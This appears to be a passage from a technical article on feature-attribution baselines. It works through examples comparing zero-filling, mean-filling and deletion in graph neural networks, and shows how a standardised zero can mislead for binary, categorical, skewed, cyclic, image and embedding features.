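A small example shows what happens to a zero-filled node. Node A has the value 1 and links to B, which has the value 2, and to C, which has the value 3. B and C have no link between them. In each layer, every node averages its own value with those of its neighbours, multiplies by a weight of 1, adds a bias of 0.5 and applies ReLU, which changes nothing here because all the numbers are positive. With every node in place, A becomes

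$$\frac{1+2+3}{3}+0.5=2.5 .$$

Now prune C, first by filling it with zero and then by deleting it:

$$\frac{1+2+0}{3}+0.5=1.5,\qquad \frac{1+2}{2}+0.5=2.0 .$$

C seems to contribute 1.0 to A in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The zero-filled C also gets a new state, $(0+1)/2+0.5=1.0$. Half of that comes from A's original value over the link, and the other half from the bias. In the second layer, C sends this 1.0 back to A.

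The next table follows the example through a second layer with the same weight and bias. It also includes a third option, where a scaled zero would stand for a node with the value 2 if the model had been trained on standardised features with a training mean of 2.

| Treatment of C | A after layer 1 | C after layer 1 | A after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Filled with raw zero | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
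| Filled with the mean, 2 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| Deleted | 2.00 | – | 2.50 |

C still passes on a significant amount of signal after it is filled with zero. Raising A's original value by 1 raises A's state after two layers by 0.44, and 0.17 of that increase returns to A through C, even though the method is meant to remove C.

The choice also affects how B and C share the credit. If A is the target and the model has one layer, the Shapley values are as follows.

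| Treatment of pruned nodes | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with raw zero | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Filled with the mean, 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Deleted | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Filling with a raw zero gives each node credit in proportion to its value. Filling with the mean gives B no credit because B's value equals the mean. Deletion gives B some credit because B raises A's average when C is absent, though B makes no difference when C is present.

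Standardisation changes what the neighbour is compared with, but node A still has the same number of neighbours. Measuring what a neighbour's existence contributes, such as whether an account's link to a known fraudster matters at all, requires a method that removes the link.

### Five ways for a blank node to matter

In the example, a zero-filled C still counts in the denominator of A's average. Other common schemes use neighbour counts differently. A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the three kinds of network that Yuan and colleagues tested, multiplies the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d$ is the number of a node's neighbours plus one for the node itself. With this rule and the same bias, A starts at 2.87 and falls to 1.65 if C is zero-filled, or to 2.00 if C is deleted.

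The GCN example also gives some support to the argument against deletion. Deleting C lowers A's count from 3 to 2, which strengthens the message that A sends to B. B's state then rises from 1.91 to 2.00 after one layer, even though B has no link to C. Zero-padding leaves B's state at 1.91. Deletion therefore changes the messages between the remaining nodes, and part of the effect it measures comes from that change. Whether this is an artefact depends on the application. In a social network, for example, a model may be right to respond to how many contacts someone has.

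**Biases.** Suppose all three nodes in the averaging example are zero-filled. Each has the state 0.5 after one layer, purely from the bias, and 1.0 after two. If the network adds up values instead of averaging them, the states after two layers are 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B and C, because A has one more link. So the output for a fully zero-filled graph can depend on the graph's structure. The structure's contribution is then included in the baseline output and isn't credited to any node.

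**Attention.** A graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the features. It computes a score for each neighbour, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A zero-filled neighbour still has a score, so it still receives a positive weight. In an extreme case where the score is minus the node's value, A's attention is 67% on itself, 24% on B and 9% on C. Filling C with zero raises its score from −3 to 0, the highest of the three, so C receives 67% of the attention while adding nothing to the sum. The weighted average drops from 1.42 to 0.42, whereas deleting C would give 1.27.

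If the score were the opposite, the value itself, C's share would fall from 67% to 9%. A trained network could behave either way, but softmax never gives a share of zero. Yuan and colleagues applied SubgraphX to a GAT that classified the sentiment of sentences but did not measure how much attention the blank words received.

Many networks normalise the node vectors between layers to keep the numbers in a convenient range, and this can undo or spread the effect of a zero. L2 normalisation, which Yuan and colleagues used in their models for two synthetic datasets, divides each vector by its length. If a zeroed node picks up a small vector such as (0.03, 0.04) from its neighbours, L2 normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8), the same result it gives for (3, 4), and the node then sends messages at full strength.

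Batch normalisation subtracts an average stored during training. If a unit's stored average is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, a state of zero becomes −2 before any further adjustment. Some graph networks instead subtract the average over the nodes of the current graph. If nodes A, B and C have values 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so A becomes −1 and B becomes 0. Setting C to zero lowers the average to 1, so A becomes 0 and B becomes 1. Pruning C therefore changes all the other nodes, whether or not they are linked to it.

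**Pooling.** To classify a whole graph, the network has to combine the final node states into one summary, usually by taking their average, maximum or sum. In the averaging example, pooling after the first layer gives these results:

| Pooling | C in place | C filled with raw zero | C deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum | 7.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

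With maximum pooling, a zero-filled node has no direct influence unless its state is the largest in the graph, which can happen when a bias or a neighbour's message raises it. With average pooling, every zero-filled node reduces the weight of the others. Yuan and colleagues used maximum pooling for molecules and sentences, and average pooling for BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset with about 25 nodes per graph. In a 25-node graph, a coalition of five nodes is averaged with 20 zero-filled ones, so its final states have one fifth of the weight they would have in a graph of their own.

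### When zero-padding and deletion agree

If nodes add up their neighbours' values and the individual messages carry no bias, zeroing a node leaves every remaining node in the same state after the first layer as removing it would, because a zero adds nothing to the sum. In the three-node graph without any bias, A becomes 3 either way.

In the second layer, zero-filling C no longer gives the same result as deleting it. C received a 1 from A in the first layer, so A becomes $3+3+1=7$, compared with $3+3=6$ after deletion. The results can differ even earlier if the network pools all node states straight after the first layer, because the pooled result then includes C's 1.

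Setting the pruned nodes back to zero after every layer, including after any normalisation that would shift them, can extend the agreement with deletion. With sum aggregation, this gives 6 in the second layer, as deletion does. Averaging would also require correcting the neighbour counts, attention would require blocking the blank nodes before the softmax, and average pooling would require leaving them out of the final count. All these corrections require access to the network's internals. SubgraphX uses only inputs and outputs, so it works with many kinds of GNN but cannot make these corrections.

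### Nodes as relays

Zero-filling a pruned node has the benefit that information from other nodes can still pass through it. Suppose A links to C, and C links to a further node D with the value 6. A two-layer network can carry information from D to A only through C. If C is zero-filled, D still raises A's final state by 1.0 in the averaging model, whereas if C is deleted, D cannot affect A and seems irrelevant in every coalition without C.

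Duval and Malliaros (2021) ran into this problem in *GraphSVX* because their method, also based on Shapley values, cuts all the links of an excluded node. They considered replacing the node's features with random or expected values, but chose isolation because it removes the node's influence on the target completely. A distant node that is alone in a coalition then has no path to the target, so GraphSVX restores a shortest path between the two and sets the nodes along it to average feature values, while the other excluded nodes stay isolated. When it prunes individual features of the target node, it also replaces them with the dataset mean.

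Isolation works less well for classifying whole graphs. Duval and Malliaros say that the same principle applies there, but their formula cuts an isolated node's links and leaves its features unchanged. In the three-node graph, an isolated C averages only with itself and reaches $3+0.5=3.5$. Maximum pooling then summarises the graph as 3.5, up from 2.5 in the intact graph. Taken literally, the procedure can therefore make a removed node more influential than it was. This does no harm to predictions about a single node, because an isolated C cannot reach the target.

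Another approach is to remove the pruned nodes from the input. GStarX, from *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2022), runs the model on only the nodes in the coalition and the links among them. It also replaces the Shapley value with the HN value, another rule from game theory, which gives no weight to combinations of nodes that have no connection. In a chain of nodes 1–2–3, the Shapley value of node 1 gives a weight of 1/6 to the case in which node 1 joins node 3 alone, while the HN value gives this case a weight of zero.

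Zhang and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls something "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of this sentence, "bad" lies between "not" and "good", which have no direct link. A coalition of "not" and "good" without "bad" would count against "good", although the sentence does not negate it. Their argument fits deletion well, because removing "bad" leaves the two words in separate pieces of the graph. It fits zero-padding less well, because the blank node for "bad" still carries messages between them. The model therefore does combine the two words, and a rule that ignored the combination would miss part of the calculation.

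Requiring explanations to be connected also limits what SubgraphX can show. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a molecule with two separate nitro groups, both relevant to whether it causes mutations. SubgraphX can show only one of them unless it includes the atoms in between. This limit comes from the search, so filling the pruned nodes with a different value would not remove it.

### When every node has the same features

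Two synthetic datasets show how much the meaning of a zero depends on feature scaling. Each graph in BA-2Motifs is a randomly grown network of 20 nodes with a five-node motif attached, and the model classifies the motif as a house or a ring. BA-Shape is a single graph of 700 nodes with 80 houses attached, and the model predicts whether each node belongs to a house and, if so, its position in the house. Every node has the same feature vector of ten ones, so the features carry no information.

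The model has therefore never seen a raw zero in training, but zero still works tolerably as a sign of absence. When nodes add up their neighbours' values, a sum of ones is a count, so filling C with zeros lowers A's count from 3 to 2, just as deleting C would. In Yuan and colleagues' example of a correct prediction on BA-2Motifs, SubgraphX picked out exactly the house.

With plain averages the same zeros produce an illusion. The average of any number of ones is 1, so every node has the same state in every layer and the network cannot distinguish a house from a ring. Its output is the same for every graph in the dataset. Yet filling C with a zero lowers A from 1.5 to 1.17 in the averaging model, and C gets credit for a prediction that no real graph could have changed. (A GCN escapes this because its weights depend on the neighbour counts.)

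Standardising the features, as the case for zero-padding seems to recommend, subtracts their mean of 1 and leaves zeros everywhere. A network trained on these inputs can still learn the structure through its biases, as in the earlier example of the blank three-node graph with sum aggregation. But every node's features already equal the baseline, so pruning changes nothing in any coalition, and every attribution is exactly zero even if the model classifies the graphs perfectly.

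The attributions correctly measure what the features contribute, but they are useless to someone who wants to know which part of the graph the model relied on. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree, and is harder to notice, whenever a model uses both features and structure. The nodes get credit for having unusual features, while the effect of their links stays in the baseline. One can easily check for this by rearranging the links of a blank graph. If the model's output changes, that is a warning sign.

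Mean filling has the same weakness, which makes one published comparison hard to explain. Duval and Malliaros describe PGM-Explainer, a rival to GraphSVX, as setting the features of an excluded node to their average over all nodes. If all nodes have the same features, this leaves the input unchanged, so the method would have nothing to learn from. Yet they report that PGM-Explainer identified the motif nodes with 0.96 accuracy on BA-Shapes and 0.91 on BA-2Motifs, compared with 0.99 on both for GraphSVX. They list the node features in these datasets as "None". If that means the usual constant, the implementation must have filled the nodes with something other than the mean.

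### Masking links instead of nodes

To find out which connections matter, one can instead leave the features alone and weaken or remove links. GNNExplainer, one of the first explanation methods for graph networks, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each link and multiplies the message along that link by it. PGExplainer trains a second network to produce such numbers. Neither needs a baseline value to remove a link, but both raise the similar question of whether a node connected by a link with weight zero still counts as a neighbour.

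In the three-node example, the result of masking the link between A and C depends on whether the network recounts A's neighbours. If it keeps dividing by 3, A gets a state of 1.5, the same as when C is filled with zero. If it recounts, A gets 2.0, the same as when C is deleted. In the second layer, the masked link also prevents C from sending anything back to A. A then reaches 1.67 with the old count and 2.5 with the new one, compared with 2.0 when C is filled with zero. So with more than one layer, masking without a recount matches neither zero-filling nor deletion.

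In an undated forum thread, *Question about GNNExplainer*, a user noticed that the code kept links of weight zero in the denominator of the average and asked whether that was a problem. The reply confirmed this and said that the zeros "make no difference". That is true of the sum but not of the average, as the difference between 1.5 and 2.0 shows. The user then objected that fractional weights shrink the combined features below their normal size. The reply was that the method works precisely by finding which links can shrink without affecting the prediction.

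The objection has some force. If we give the link between A and C a weight of 0.5 and keep the old count, A becomes $(1+2+1.5)/3+0.5=2.0$. Half a link has the same effect here as no link and no neighbour. Duval and Malliaros call the general difficulty "introduced evidence", because a graph with fractional links contains something that the original did not, and the model may respond to it. A learned weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a link is half as important as one with a weight of 1.

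*COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) looks for the smallest change to a graph that makes the model predict a different class, and it may alter both links and node features. During the search, links have fractional weights so that the method can follow the slope of its objective. A threshold then makes each link either present or absent in the final graph. CF-GNNExplainer, an earlier method that *COMBINEX* builds on, only removes links, and does so until the prediction changes. Explanations of this kind don't require a definition of a neutral node, because they compare the real graph with another specific graph. However, they don't divide the credit among the nodes, and the thresholded graph can still be unlike anything in the training data.

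### Zeros against deletion in trained models

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) directly compares filling nodes with zeros and deleting them, though as ways to cope with missing data rather than to explain a model. Tran and colleagues represented each app as a graph whose nodes are functions and whose links are calls between them. Some functions belong to the Android system, so their code is not in the app and their code-based features are missing. The researchers either filled these gaps with zeros or deleted those nodes and their links, then trained four kinds of network on the resulting graphs.

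They tested the networks on malware types seen in training and on new types from the same families. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, over several choices of features. GCN and GIN are message-passing networks like those described so far. GPS and Exphormer are graph transformers, which add attention between nodes that may not be linked in the original graph.

| Network | Known types, deleted | Known types, zero-filled | New types, deleted | New types, zero-filled |
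|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.2 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| GIN | 94.8 | 94.9 | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| GPS | 94.9 | 95.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Exphormer | 95.0 | 95.0 | 55.3 | 57.0 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that deletion suits message-passing networks and zeros suit graph transformers. These figures alone seem to support this only weakly, because the differences are small and the standard deviation of some results over three training runs was about two percentage points. The conclusion is more convincing after a further test, which applied three techniques for adapting a trained network to new data without labels. Eleven of the twelve resulting comparisons on the new types of malware followed the pattern. With T3A, one of the three techniques, the GCN reached 63.4% with deletion and 59.5% with zeros, whereas GPS reached 52.0% with deletion and 56.5% with zeros.

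They suggest that missing features mislead the simpler networks, while transformers can learn to work around them. This agrees with the three-node example, in which an averaging network cannot discount a blank neighbour. An attention layer can learn to give blank nodes a small weight if its training data includes them.

That proviso limits how far the study's results apply to explanations. These networks had zero-filled nodes in their inputs throughout training, and those nodes were always of a particular kind, mostly system functions. An explanation method puts zeros on arbitrary nodes, and the network being explained may never have been trained with zero-filled nodes, so a transformer's tolerance of them may not carry over. Training does seem to remove most of the gap between filling nodes with zeros and deleting them. When Tran and colleagues went on to train all the weights on labelled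 examples of the new malware, the gap was at most 0.8 percentage points for every network.

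## Finding the features for which a scaled zero still misleads

A scaled zero always stands for the training mean, but that mean can be a value that nearly every case has, that no case has, or that the model treats specially. Some of these problems can be found in the data before anyone runs the model. One check is the share of training values that lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean, which is about 20% for a normally distributed feature. If the share is close to zero, pruning inserts a value that hardly ever occurred in training. If it is close to 100%, pruning leaves most cases almost unchanged, so the feature gets almost no credit in those cases.

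### Binary features

Suppose a fraud model adds 5 points to its score when a payment comes from a new device, which happens in 2% of payments. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}=0.14$, so the scaled values are

$$\frac{0-0.02}{0.14}\approx-0.14\quad\text{(known device)},\qquad \frac{1-0.02}{0.14}=7.0\quad\text{(new device)}.$$

Filling with zero barely changes a payment from a known device. Its attribution is −0.1, while a payment from a new device gets +4.9.

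In a linear model, −0.1 is exactly what marginal replacement gives, and it correctly reflects that a known device is nothing unusual. But a reader may conclude that devices hardly affect the model's output. With 100 such warning signs, each present in 2% of payments, a payment with none of them gets −0.1 for each sign. These add up to −10, yet none of the signs would appear near the top of a ranking.

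Izzo and colleagues note that an absent feature would get no credit with raw 0/1 coding. Standardisation helps only to the extent that the feature is common. If fewer than about 6% of cases have a feature, its absence is coded within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero, so the share of ones in each column is enough to identify these features.

When 50% of cases have the feature, its scaled values are −1 and 1, so zero never occurs. Replacing the feature's value with zero still works well for a linear model, giving attributions of +2.5 and −2.5, but not for a decision tree. For example, a tree might output 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, with its threshold halfway between the two values. If 49% of cases have the feature, a pruned value falls on the "absent" side, so presence gets an attribution of 1 and absence gets 0. If 51% have it, the pruned value falls on the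 "present" side, and the attributions become 0 and −1. Marginal replacement gives 0.51 and −0.49 in the first dataset and 0.49 and −0.51 in the second, so a small difference in the data changes the attributions only slightly.

Whoever codes the data can also move a case closer to the average. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagine a lender whose model rejects a 30-year-old. Thirty is unusually young for the lender's customers, so age comes out as important. When the lender explains the same decision by the same model with age in two bands, age loses most of its importance because "below 50" is so common. If 75% of customers are under 50, for instance, the scaled value for that band is only 0.58.

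For one person in American survey data on income, sorting ages into 12 bands of equal width moved age from first to fifth in importance. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could hide discrimination this way. They used SHAP, which averages over data instead of filling in zeros, so replacing the zeros with an average would not remove the problem.

### One-hot categories

Pipelines often use one-hot encoding, which turns a category into binary columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that a valid set of these columns always contains exactly one 1 and otherwise zeros. Scaled zeros break this rule because each one stands for its column's mean. If 60% of customers live in region A, 30% in B and 10% in C, pruning all three columns creates a customer with values of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and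 0.1 for C.

Pruning the columns one at a time is worse. Suppose a model multiplies a standardised feature $z$ by a regional rate, which is 10 if the A column is above ½, otherwise 4 if the B column is above ½, and otherwise 0. For a customer in region B with $z=1$, the prediction is 4. If we keep only $z$ and the A column, which is 0 for this customer, the pruned B column contains 0.3. The model then applies region C's rate of 0, although C is neither the customer's region nor the most common one.

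If the three regional columns enter and leave the coalition together, region gets an attribution of −3 and $z$ gets 7. If they enter and leave separately, their attributions sum to −2.33 and $z$ gets 6.33. Both pairs add up to 4, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, show that the common practice of summing the columns' attributions is wrong in general and also distorts the attributions of the other features. Treating the columns as one player gives the same result as explaining the original category. They prove this for conditional replacement, but the regional example shows the same discrepancy with mean filling. In their example, which used a linear formula whose coefficients depended on a three-way category, summing could reverse the sign of an attribution. Summing is harmless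 if the model is linear in the columns, because each column then contributes the same amount in every coalition.

Separate columns can also be confusing to read. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a non-smoker described by two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". The explanation may credit the person twice, once for being a non-smoker and once for not being a smoker. They add up the columns, which avoids the double reading but not the problem that Amoukou and colleagues describe.

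Grouping the columns only ensures that the model never receives part of one region and part of another customer's average. The pruned value still isn't a real category. How coarse the categories are also matters. Hwang and colleagues found that merging White people with either Asian or Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

### Categories stored as numbers

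Some pipelines store a categorical feature as integers in one column. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) uses a feature coded 0, 1, 2 and 3 to show that a raw zero can be an ordinary category and not a sign of absence. Haug, Zürn and colleagues argue that a zero baseline makes the attributions meaningless in that case.

Standardising category codes only changes which arbitrary category zero represents. Suppose an insurer codes cars as 0, motorcycles as 1 and vans as 2, and its customers' vehicles are 45% cars, 10% motorcycles and 45% vans. The mean code is 1, so replacing the standardised code with zero turns every vehicle into a motorcycle, the rarest of the three. If the insurer had coded motorcycles as 0, cars as 1 and vans as 2, the mean would be 1.35, which a tree with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 would treat as a car.

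Shifting or rescaling a feature doesn't change which point its mean baseline represents, but renumbering its categories can. The attributions can therefore change even if someone rebuilds the tree to give every customer the same prediction as before. Columns of category codes are easy to find because they contain only a few distinct whole numbers. Genuine counts do too, but values between counts make sense as averages, such as 2.5 children, while a value between the codes for car and motorcycle has no meaning.

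### Skewed counts and measurements with two peaks

Suppose ten customers have made 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 26 late payments. The mean is 3, and nine of the ten are below it. A model adds one point of risk for anyone with at least two late payments. Pruning the count sets it to the mean, 3, which is high enough to add the point. The eight customers with fewer than two late payments therefore each get an attribution of −1, and the customer with 26 gets 0. Marginal replacement gives those eight −0.2 each and the customer with 26 +0.8, because two customers in ten have the extra point.

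Mean filling thus makes ordinary behaviour look exceptionally good and the worst record in the data look irrelevant. A large gap between the mean and the median (here 3 and 0) reveals such features, as does a lopsided range after scaling (here −0.39 to 2.99).

If a feature's distribution has two peaks, its mean can fall in the gap between them. For example, a machine that draws 1 kW when idle and 9 kW when running, each about half the time, has a mean draw of 5 kW and a standard deviation of 4 kW. Suppose a draw of 3 to 7 kW indicates a fault, and a model outputs 1 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Pruning the standardised reading sets it to zero, which corresponds to 5 kW, so the model outputs 1. A machine running normally therefore gets an attribution of −1 for not having a fault, even though hardly any machine in the data has one. Marginal replacement gives it an attribution of roughly zero.

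The summary statistics of the scaled column show no problem, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no extreme values. Only a histogram or a count of the values near zero reveals the gap there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that a mean baseline may lie on or near the data and still be highly atypical.

### Hours, months and angles

The average of 23:00 and 01:00 should be midnight, but $(23+1)/2=12$, so the scaled zero stands for noon. If one counts the hours from noon instead, the same times become 11 and 13, and their mean of 12 stands for midnight. The baseline depends on where the cycle starts, and standardisation can't correct this because moving the start wraps some values round instead of shifting them all equally.

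Checking the histogram often misses cyclic features. If events occur evenly throughout the day, about 14% of their times lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean, which looks unremarkable. Recognising a cyclic feature requires knowing what it measures. A feature is cyclic if its largest and smallest values are neighbours, like December and January or 359° and 0°.

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, give the example of rotation angles in physics, which run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. An angle of zero is a specific direction, not an absence of information. If the angles are evenly distributed, their mean is already zero, so the baseline still points in that direction after standardising. Bardhan and colleagues also object that some physical features can never be zero, but this applies only to raw zeros.

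One study tested a zero vector as the baseline for a network that separates simulated collisions involving a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary collisions. The researchers ranked the features by integrated gradients, then retrained the network on only the top-ranked ones. With fewer than about 15 features, the ranking from the zero vector gave lower accuracy than a ranking averaged over about 200 ordinary collisions. The paper does not mention standardising the inputs, which were mainly momenta, masses and distances. The result is evidence against using a zero vector whose meaning is unclear, but it doesn't show how much a cyclic feature distorts the ranking.

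Many pipelines replace an hour with two columns, the sine and cosine of its angle on a 24-hour dial. The average of 23:00 and 01:00 then lies close to midnight. But if events are spread evenly over the day, both columns average zero, which is the centre of the dial and matches no time of day. The two columns should also enter and leave a coalition together, for the same reason as one-hot columns.

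### No credit for being normal

A feature can have a perfectly ordinary distribution and still cause trouble, because an input that equals the mean always gets an attribution of zero. This matters most when average values are what the model rewards. Take

$$f(z)=-z^2,$$

a health score that is highest when a standardised measurement is exactly average. A patient with $z=0$ scores 0. Filling with zero changes nothing, so the measurement gets no credit, although a patient with $z=2$ would have scored −4. Under marginal replacement, the pruned score is the population average of $-z^2$, which is −1, and the normal patient gets +1 for being healthier than average.

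Now suppose the score is the sum of ten such terms and the patient is average on all ten measurements. The patient has the best possible score, 10 points above the population average, but every attribution is zero. The attributions therefore don't explain why the model scores this patient as healthy, whereas marginal replacement would credit each measurement with +1.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the blind spot with blood sugar. With a raw zero baseline, a patient whose blood sugar was zero would get no attribution for it, although that level would be fatal. Standardisation moves the blind spot from zero, a level no living patient has, to the average, which many patients are close to. About 8% of a normally distributed population lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean, and under $-z^2$ each of those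 people gets an attribution of at most 0.01 in size.

The sign of the attribution also becomes less informative. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, want the sign to show whether increasing a feature pushes a case towards a class, for instance whether a larger hippocampus, a region of the brain, points to a healthy person rather than one with Alzheimer's disease. Under $-z^2$, patients at $z=2$ and $z=-2$ both get −4, which correctly shows that the value is harmful but not whether it is too high or too low.

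A histogram of $z$ cannot reveal this problem. Recognising it requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that blood pressure, body temperature and room humidity are all healthy at moderate values and harmful at both extremes.

### How GNNExplainer treats an informative zero

Methods that multiply a feature by a learned number instead of switching it off have the same weakness. Besides its numbers for links, GNNExplainer learns one number $F_j$ between 0 and 1 for each node feature $j$, shared by all nodes in the part of the graph it explains. The simplest way to use these numbers is to multiply the features by them, but Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) point out in *GNNExplainer* that this can miss important features whose values are close to zero.

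If a feature is zero at every node in that part of the graph, multiplying it by $F_j$ still gives zero, so changing $F_j$ has no effect on the prediction. Ying and colleagues also penalise large masks to keep explanations short. Since nothing offsets this penalty, it lowers $F_j$, and the method reports the feature as unimportant regardless of how the model uses it.

Their remedy is to fill the gap with values drawn from the data. If $X_S$ holds the real features and $Z$ a random sample from their empirical distribution, the model receives

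$$X=Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With $F_j=1$ the real value passes through unchanged, and with $F_j=0$ the random value takes its place. The method draws new samples as it adjusts the mask, so $F_j$ has to work for many different replacements.

For the health score $-z^2$ and a real value of $z=0$, the formula gives the model an input of $(1-F)Z$. Its average output is $-(1-F)^2$, because a standardised feature has an average square of 1. This average is −1 if the mask drops the feature ($F=0$), −0.25 at $F=0.5$ and 0 if the mask keeps it ($F=1$). Dropping the feature now lowers the average score, which favours keeping it. Using random values amounts to marginal replacement, so implausible combinations can still occur.

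Implementations of GNNExplainer may not include the remedy. Lightrun's *Edge masking in GNNExplainer implementation*, a repost of a developer forum question, quotes the central loop from PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks. The loop multiplies the features by the mask and draws no samples, which amounts to gradual zero-filling. The post gives no version number, and a later release may differ, so anyone using GNNExplainer with standardised features would need to check that line in their own copy.

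### Six baselines on five datasets

How much these problems matter for ordinary tables has to be measured. Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five datasets: movement recordings (561 features), card payments (30), US communities (100), emails (57) and criminal defendants (11). They standardised the continuous features and coded the non-numeric categories as integers.

They trained a small neural network and explained it with integrated gradients and two related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. For KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling coalitions, they used a support vector machine instead. The six baselines were a constant, a sample of training data, the case with added Gaussian noise, a blurred version of the case, uniformly random values, and the observation farthest from the case.

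Haug and colleagues scored a baseline by replacing the most highly attributed features with random noise and measuring the drop in the model's F1 score. F1 combines the share of the model's positive classifications that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A steep drop suggests that the highest attributions went to features the model needs.

No baseline was best throughout. The constant, the training sample, the Gaussian noise and the blur were competitive on average. Uniform values and the farthest observation often barely beat a random reference, if at all, perhaps because they lie far from real data. On the card payments, all six did equally well.

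This is fairly encouraging for a scaled zero, with two reservations. First, Haug and colleagues name zero as an example of a constant baseline but do not state which constant they used. If it was zero, it stood for the average in the standardised columns and for whichever category was coded 0 in the integer columns. Second, they kept the categorical features because leaving them out made no significant difference to the scores, so the scores can't show whether the baseline was sensible for those features.

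The scores also average over many cases and features, so a baseline can rank the important features well overall and still give a patient with normal readings an empty explanation.

### Word vectors and pixels

An all-zero word embedding does not correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues still defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least possible importance. This is a better argument than convention, but it depends on how the embeddings were produced. Standardising each coordinate would not make zero a real word either, since zero would then represent an average of the whole vocabulary.

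In images, the scaled zero is a colour. The mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Grey is not a neutral replacement, because elephants and roads are grey too, and a grey square pasted onto a face has edges and corners that the network can respond to. Pixels that match the baseline colour get no credit, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that random colours have the same problem wherever they match the image.

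*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) found that maps made with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that a black baseline, which is common for images of diabetic eye disease, can leave the lesion itself with no importance. Centring the pixel values would fix this for dark lesions but cause the same problem for grey ones.

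| Feature type | What a scaled zero stands for | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare binary feature | Almost certainly absent | Absence gets almost no credit |
| Balanced binary feature | Half present | A tree treats it as fully present or fully absent |
| One-hot category | A blend of all categories | Separate columns form impossible mixtures |
| Numbered category | A point on an arbitrary scale | Renumbering changes the attributions |
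| Skewed count | More than most cases have | Ordinary cases look exceptional |
| Two-peaked measurement | A value in the gap | The comparison is with a case that hardly exists |
| Hour, month or angle | A point that depends on where the cycle starts | The comparison is with an arbitrary time or direction |
| Measurement with a healthy middle | The healthiest value | Being normal gets no credit |
| Word embedding | A vector that belongs to no word | The model may respond to the strange vector |
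| Pixel | Often mid-grey | Grey objects get no credit, and patches add edges |

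## Testing whether the average input is neutral for the model

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small models for testing explanation methods, uses a zero baseline by default because zero is "typically considered a neutral choice". "Neutral" can mean at least three things: that the feature has its average value, that the model's output favours no decision, or that the filled-in input resembles the training data. Standardising the features guarantees only the first. The other two depend on the model and on how the features vary together. Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral baseline may not exist.

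### The prediction at the average and the average prediction

Suppose a bank's model uses one standardised feature $z$, the applicant's debts, to predict the probability that a loan will default. It computes the score $s=-2+3z$ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For an applicant with average debts ($z=0$), the predicted probability is 0.12. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average predicted probability over all applicants is 0.28.

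The two numbers differ because the curve bends. An applicant one standard deviation above the average has a probability of 0.73, which is 0.61 higher than at the average. An applicant one standard deviation below has a probability of 0.01, which is only 0.11 lower.

The choice of replacement can change the sign of an attribution. An applicant with $z=0.2$ has a default probability of 0.20. Debts get an attribution of +0.08 with a scaled zero as the baseline, but −0.08 with marginal replacement, because 0.20 is below the population average. The signs differ for every applicant between $z=0$ and $z=0.36$, or about one in seven.

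For a smooth model $f$ of several standardised features, a second-order Taylor expansion around zero gives the approximate size of the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]\approx f(0)+\frac12\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i^2}(0)+\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}(0).$$

The first-order terms drop out because each feature averages zero. The squared features average 1, and the products of different features average their correlations $\rho_{ij}$. In a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so there is no gap. For the model $z_1z_2$ the formula is exact and gives $\rho$, the difference found earlier between the two kinds of replacement.

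The approximation works well only if the curve bends gently over the range of the data. The table shows what happens in the loan model with different slopes.

| Score | Probability at $z=0$ | Average probability | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2+0.5z$ | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| $-2+z$ | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| $-2+3z$ | 0.119 | 0.283 | 0.479 |

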